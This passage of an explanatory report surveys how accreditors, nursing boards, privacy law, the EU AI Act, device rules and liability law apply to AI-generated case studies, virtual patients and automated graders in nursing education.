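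For a single school, requirements for the checking process are more realistic than an error limit. An outsider can confirm from the records that a qualified nurse checked every dose against a named protocol, even if the school has produced only five cases. Professional bodies could set these minimum steps and let each school choose the model and teaching method. They could also ask schools to share their correction logs, sorted by severity, which would eventually provide enough data to set a sensible error limit.

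## What do regulators and laws require?

A nursing school that teaches a wrong dose from an AI-generated case study is more likely to have broken a general rule on teaching quality than a rule on AI. Accreditors and nursing boards can withdraw a programme's approval, but they wrote most of their rules without AI in mind. Privacy law covers the patient and student data that a school enters into an AI model, and the European Union's AI Act adds duties for AI systems used to admit, grade or monitor students. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN's education agency, offer non-binding advice.

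### Nursing accreditors in the United States

Accreditation is a voluntary peer review of a programme's quality. The Commission on Collegiate Nursing Education (CCNE) accredits bachelor's and graduate programmes. In July, CCNE (2026) announced new standards that replace the 2024 edition at the start of 2027. The new edition, CCNE's *Standards for Accreditation of Baccalaureate and Graduate Nursing Programs* (2026), never mentions AI, but several of its general requirements cover generated material. The right-hand column gives a reasonable reading of them, not CCNE's own:

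| CCNE requirement | What it implies for generated material |
|---|---|
| Teachers have academic and practical preparation in the areas they teach. | Someone who knows sepsis care approves the sepsis case. |
| Case studies and simulations support the expected outcomes. | A case that gives away the diagnosis can't teach students to recognise it. |
| Students prepare to care for diverse people. | The school checks who appears across the whole set of cases. |
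| Faculty evaluate each student's performance. | A model may suggest a score, but a teacher decides the grade. |
| Faculty regularly evaluate their teaching practices. | The school reviews its record of errors and corrections. |

The rule on grading is the firmest of these, because schools must document that faculty are responsible for grading every course and clinical experience. Faculty may consult preceptors, the practising nurses who guide students on placement, but remain responsible for the final evaluation. An AI score could probably be used in the same way, but a school would struggle to defend a system that issued final grades by itself.

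However, CCNE is unlikely to catch a single wrong dose. Programmes submit only examples of their course content, and the numerical targets are broad, such as a licensing examination pass rate of 80%, which one faulty case would hardly change.

The Accreditation Commission for Education in Nursing (ACEN) accredits programmes at every level, from practical nursing upwards. The glossary in ACEN's *2023 Accreditation Manual for Nursing Education Programs* has no entry for AI, but it advises against high-stakes testing, in which one evaluation decides whether a student passes a course or graduates. It also tells schools to use commercial tests only for the purposes their developers intended. A school that bought a virtual patient for practice and then used it to decide who passes would go against both recommendations.

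ACEN could still add a rule on AI. *A New Blueprint for Quality Nursing Education* (Ard, 2026) reports that volunteers are drafting new standards, which will apply to all accreditation visits from January 2029. ACEN's *Balancing Innovation and Integrity* (2026) announces a journal article in which ACEN directors describe benefits of AI such as higher productivity, but the article creates no duties for schools.

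The third accreditor, the National League for Nursing's commission (NLN CNEA), released new standards in June 2026 and calls them streamlined and more flexible. Programmes have until July 1, 2027 to comply, according to NLN CNEA's *Standards of Accreditation*.

### State boards and simulation hours

State boards of nursing approve the programmes that prepare students for a licence, and many boards limit how far simulation can replace practice with real patients. NCSBN (2024), the national council of these boards, found that 41 of 60 jurisdictions regulated simulation in registered-nurse programmes in 2022, up from 21 in 2014.

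States set different limits on how much clinical time simulation can replace. Washington's *WAC 246-840-534* allows it to replace up to 50% of a course's clinical hours, although the Washington State Board of Nursing reopened its education rules for possible changes in December 2025. North Carolina's *21 N.C. Admin. Code 36.0321* sets a limit of 25% per course for programmes without national accreditation.

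Oklahoma's rules, revised in July 2026, come closest to covering AI virtual patients. The Oklahoma Board of Nursing's *Simulated Patient Care Experience (SPCE) for Registered and Practical Nursing Programs Guidelines* (2026) allow fully approved programmes to replace up to 30% or 50% of a course's clinical hours with simulation, depending on the programme's total. Computer-based and virtual-reality simulations that rely on "algorithms and predefined patient findings" may fill only a tenth of that allowance. In a course with 300 clinical hours and a 30% limit, students could spend 90 hours in simulation, but only 9 of those with such software. It is unclear whether a generative virtual patient falls under this tighter limit, because it generates its replies from a script fixed in advance, so a cautious school would assume that it does.

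Oklahoma also requires simulations to be current, evidence-based and peer reviewed. Of these state rules, this one comes closest to requiring a check of generated scenarios, although the guidelines don't define how many peers must review a scenario or what they should compare it with. The board recommends against high-stakes evaluation in simulations that replace clinical hours.

A written case that students discuss in class does not use up any of these hours. Some published limits are not legally binding. In an NCSBN newsletter, Nancy Spector (2026) lists quality indicators that boards can use as benchmarks. One is that direct patient care makes up at least half of the clinical experience in every clinical course. Another is that simulation teachers have a recognised certificate or have completed a training programme.

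### The United Kingdom

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) approves British nursing programmes and sets standards for them. These standards let students complete up to 600 of their 2,300 practice hours through simulation. *Generative AI in healthcare education*, by Rodger, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reports that the NMC had no explicit guidance on AI in July 2025. The NMC had promised clear standards on AI in a revised Code due in 2027. The Code governs individual nurses' conduct, so the revision may still not cover how universities should check teaching cases.

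The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates physiotherapists, paramedics and others, already had some guidance for education providers. It asks them to protect academic integrity and help teachers and students become "AI literate".

### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act places the heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk because of their intended purpose. For education, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists these as systems that determine access to education, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor students' behaviour during tests. The list focuses on decisions about students and does not include writing teaching material, so a tool that writes a wrong insulin dose into a lesson can fall outside the high-risk class.

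A 2026 amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus, changed several duties and dates. It entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main dates for schools are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 |
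| AI literacy of staff | February 2, 2025, in weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for high-risk systems in education | December 2, 2027 |

The last date was originally August 2, 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes the extra time companies had to mark the output of older systems.

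The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed the AI literacy duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty too burdensome, especially for small firms. For a nursing school, a training session on hallucinations and local protocols would be a sensible measure. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the school's behalf, but it is unclear whether this includes students.

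### A generated case, a virtual patient and an automated grader

Suppose a teacher in Dublin uses a chatbot to draft a case about low blood glucose. The case does not assess anyone, so the high-risk rules should not apply. The chatbot's company must add a mark to the output that software can detect, but the teacher has no general duty to label a case handed out in class. The Act requires a visible label on certain public-interest text and on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. A generated video that imitates a real nurse would need a visible label.

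A virtual patient that only converses with students needs little more than a notice that it is an AI system. If it also scores their interviews, it can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the high-risk list includes evaluating learning outcomes, even when the results only guide further learning. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports an exception for learning that does not lead to accreditation, such as a language app. A nursing degree leads to a professional qualification, so a school should be wary of relying on this exception. Software that rates empathy from a student's voice or face may also break the ban on emotion recognition, especially if the rating affects a mark. Scoring the words in a transcript is less likely to break the ban.

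An automated grader is the clearest high-risk case under the EU AI Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that it remains high-risk even if a teacher approves each mark, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some supporting tasks, and one of its examples is a tool that flags inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given.

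From December 2027, a school that uses a high-risk AI grading system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students about it. The provider has heavier duties, including managing risks, preparing technical documentation and ensuring appropriate accuracy. A school that turns a general chatbot into a grader can take on the provider's duties, because the EU AI Act treats anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose as its provider.

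The classification of borderline tools could still change, because the guidelines that these law firms discuss are only a draft, published in May as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

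### Patient records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable person and gives health data extra protection. Replacing a name with a code does not make a record anonymous if someone could reasonably work out who the patient is. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU.

The American health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic details smaller than a state, exact dates and ages over 89. A hospital that removes the identifiers must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

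Suppose a record describes a 93-year-old farmer whose own tractor crushed his leg on March 3. Under the second method, the hospital would remove his name, his town, the day and month, and his exact age. The record would still mention the tractor accident, so anyone who read about it in the local newspaper could recognise him. That could be enough to make the case personal data under the GDPR. Asking a model to rewrite the record doesn't solve the problem if the new version keeps the same unusual combination of facts. The teacher would also have already sent the original to the company.

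HIPAA allows hospitals to use patient information in supervised student training, but a company that handles identifiable records for a hospital must first sign a contract called a business associate agreement. The GDPR also requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on a school's behalf. A teacher's personal chatbot account normally includes neither contract. Teachers can avoid most of these difficulties by inventing the patient and basing only the treatment on a guideline.

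### Student data

Marked essays, feedback and recorded interviews with a virtual patient can be personal data about students. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education funds. A school can share student records with a software company without each student's consent if the company does work that the school's own staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the law limits when the company can pass them on.

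A university can meet these conditions through its contract with a vendor, but a teacher who pastes a named student's essay into a public chatbot probably can't. Deleting the name may not be enough, because a reflective essay about a student's only placement on a small ward can identify the student, the supervising nurse and the patient.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A failing mark that bars a student from the next placement could be such a decision, so the rule may already apply to some automated graders before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

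### Do medical-device rules apply?

Ordinary teaching software is not a medical device in the EU or the United States, because device law covers products intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating real patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on device software lists training tools, including games that simulate a cardiac arrest, as examples of software outside its device rules.

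Device regulators don't review ordinary teaching software, so no approval process checks the doses it gives before students see them. A tool's regulatory status can change if students take it onto a ward. If a company promotes its care-plan tutor as a way to choose insulin doses for actual patients, a disclaimer that the product is "for education" may not keep it outside device law. Schools should therefore block real patient data in teaching tools and tell students not to use the tools for decisions about care.

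### International guidance and rules elsewhere

WHO's 2024 guidance covers large multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text. WHO names medical and nursing education as one of their five main uses in health, and suggests simulated conversations with patients and texts adapted to each student. It also warns of automation bias and of false information that could lower the quality of teaching. WHO addresses its recommendations to governments, developers and health services, and sets no accuracy standard for teaching cases.

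In its non-binding *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023), UNESCO asks institutions to check that a tool is ethically and educationally suitable before they adopt it. The guidance's best-known proposal, a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with chatbots, is largely irrelevant to nursing students. The European Commission has updated its advice for teachers to cover generative AI, but this advice is also non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

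American schools have little federal guidance on AI specific to nursing. AONL's *Nursing leaders object to omission of nurses from administration's AI plan* (2026) reports that the administration's policy framework sets out seven legislative priorities but does not discuss nursing or the wider healthcare workforce.

South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI and to label its output. The law's list of high-impact uses includes evaluating students in preschools and schools, but not in universities. An automated grader used in a Korean nursing degree could therefore be free of duties that will apply to the same product in the EU.

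China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that offer the technology to the public to take measures to improve its accuracy. The rules exempt educational institutions that develop or use it without offering it to the public. A university that limits a case generator to its own teachers may be exempt, while one that opens a virtual patient to everyone online would probably have to comply.

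### Who answers for a taught error?

Rodger and colleagues name several parties who might be accountable for AI errors in health education: the companies that build the models, students who don't check the output, regulators, and institutions and teachers who provide too little guidance. They recommend that universities set out who is responsible for what, and that students face consequences for using AI content uncritically. Those consequences seem fair when a student chose to consult a chatbot, but much less fair when, for example, a nurse gives ten times the right dose of insulin after learning the figure two years earlier from a generated case that the school had approved.

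The nurse and the hospital would probably be held responsible first. Nurses are responsible for the medicines they give, and a hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. A patient who sued the school would have to prove that the teaching case caused the overdose, even though the nurse should also have checked the prescription and the hospital's protocol. The link is more direct if a student makes the mistake on placement, where the school or hospital may have supervised badly.

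American courts have generally refused to hold schools liable for poor teaching. In *Moore v. Vanderloo* (1986), a woman who had a stroke after a chiropractor treated her neck sued both him and the college that had trained him. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected her claim of educational malpractice against the college. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, and a school that knew a dose was wrong and kept teaching it would have a weaker defense.

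Suing the AI company would also be difficult. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defect can seek compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. However, its recitals state that information is not a product, and a court could treat a wrong dose in a patient case as information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older law that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.
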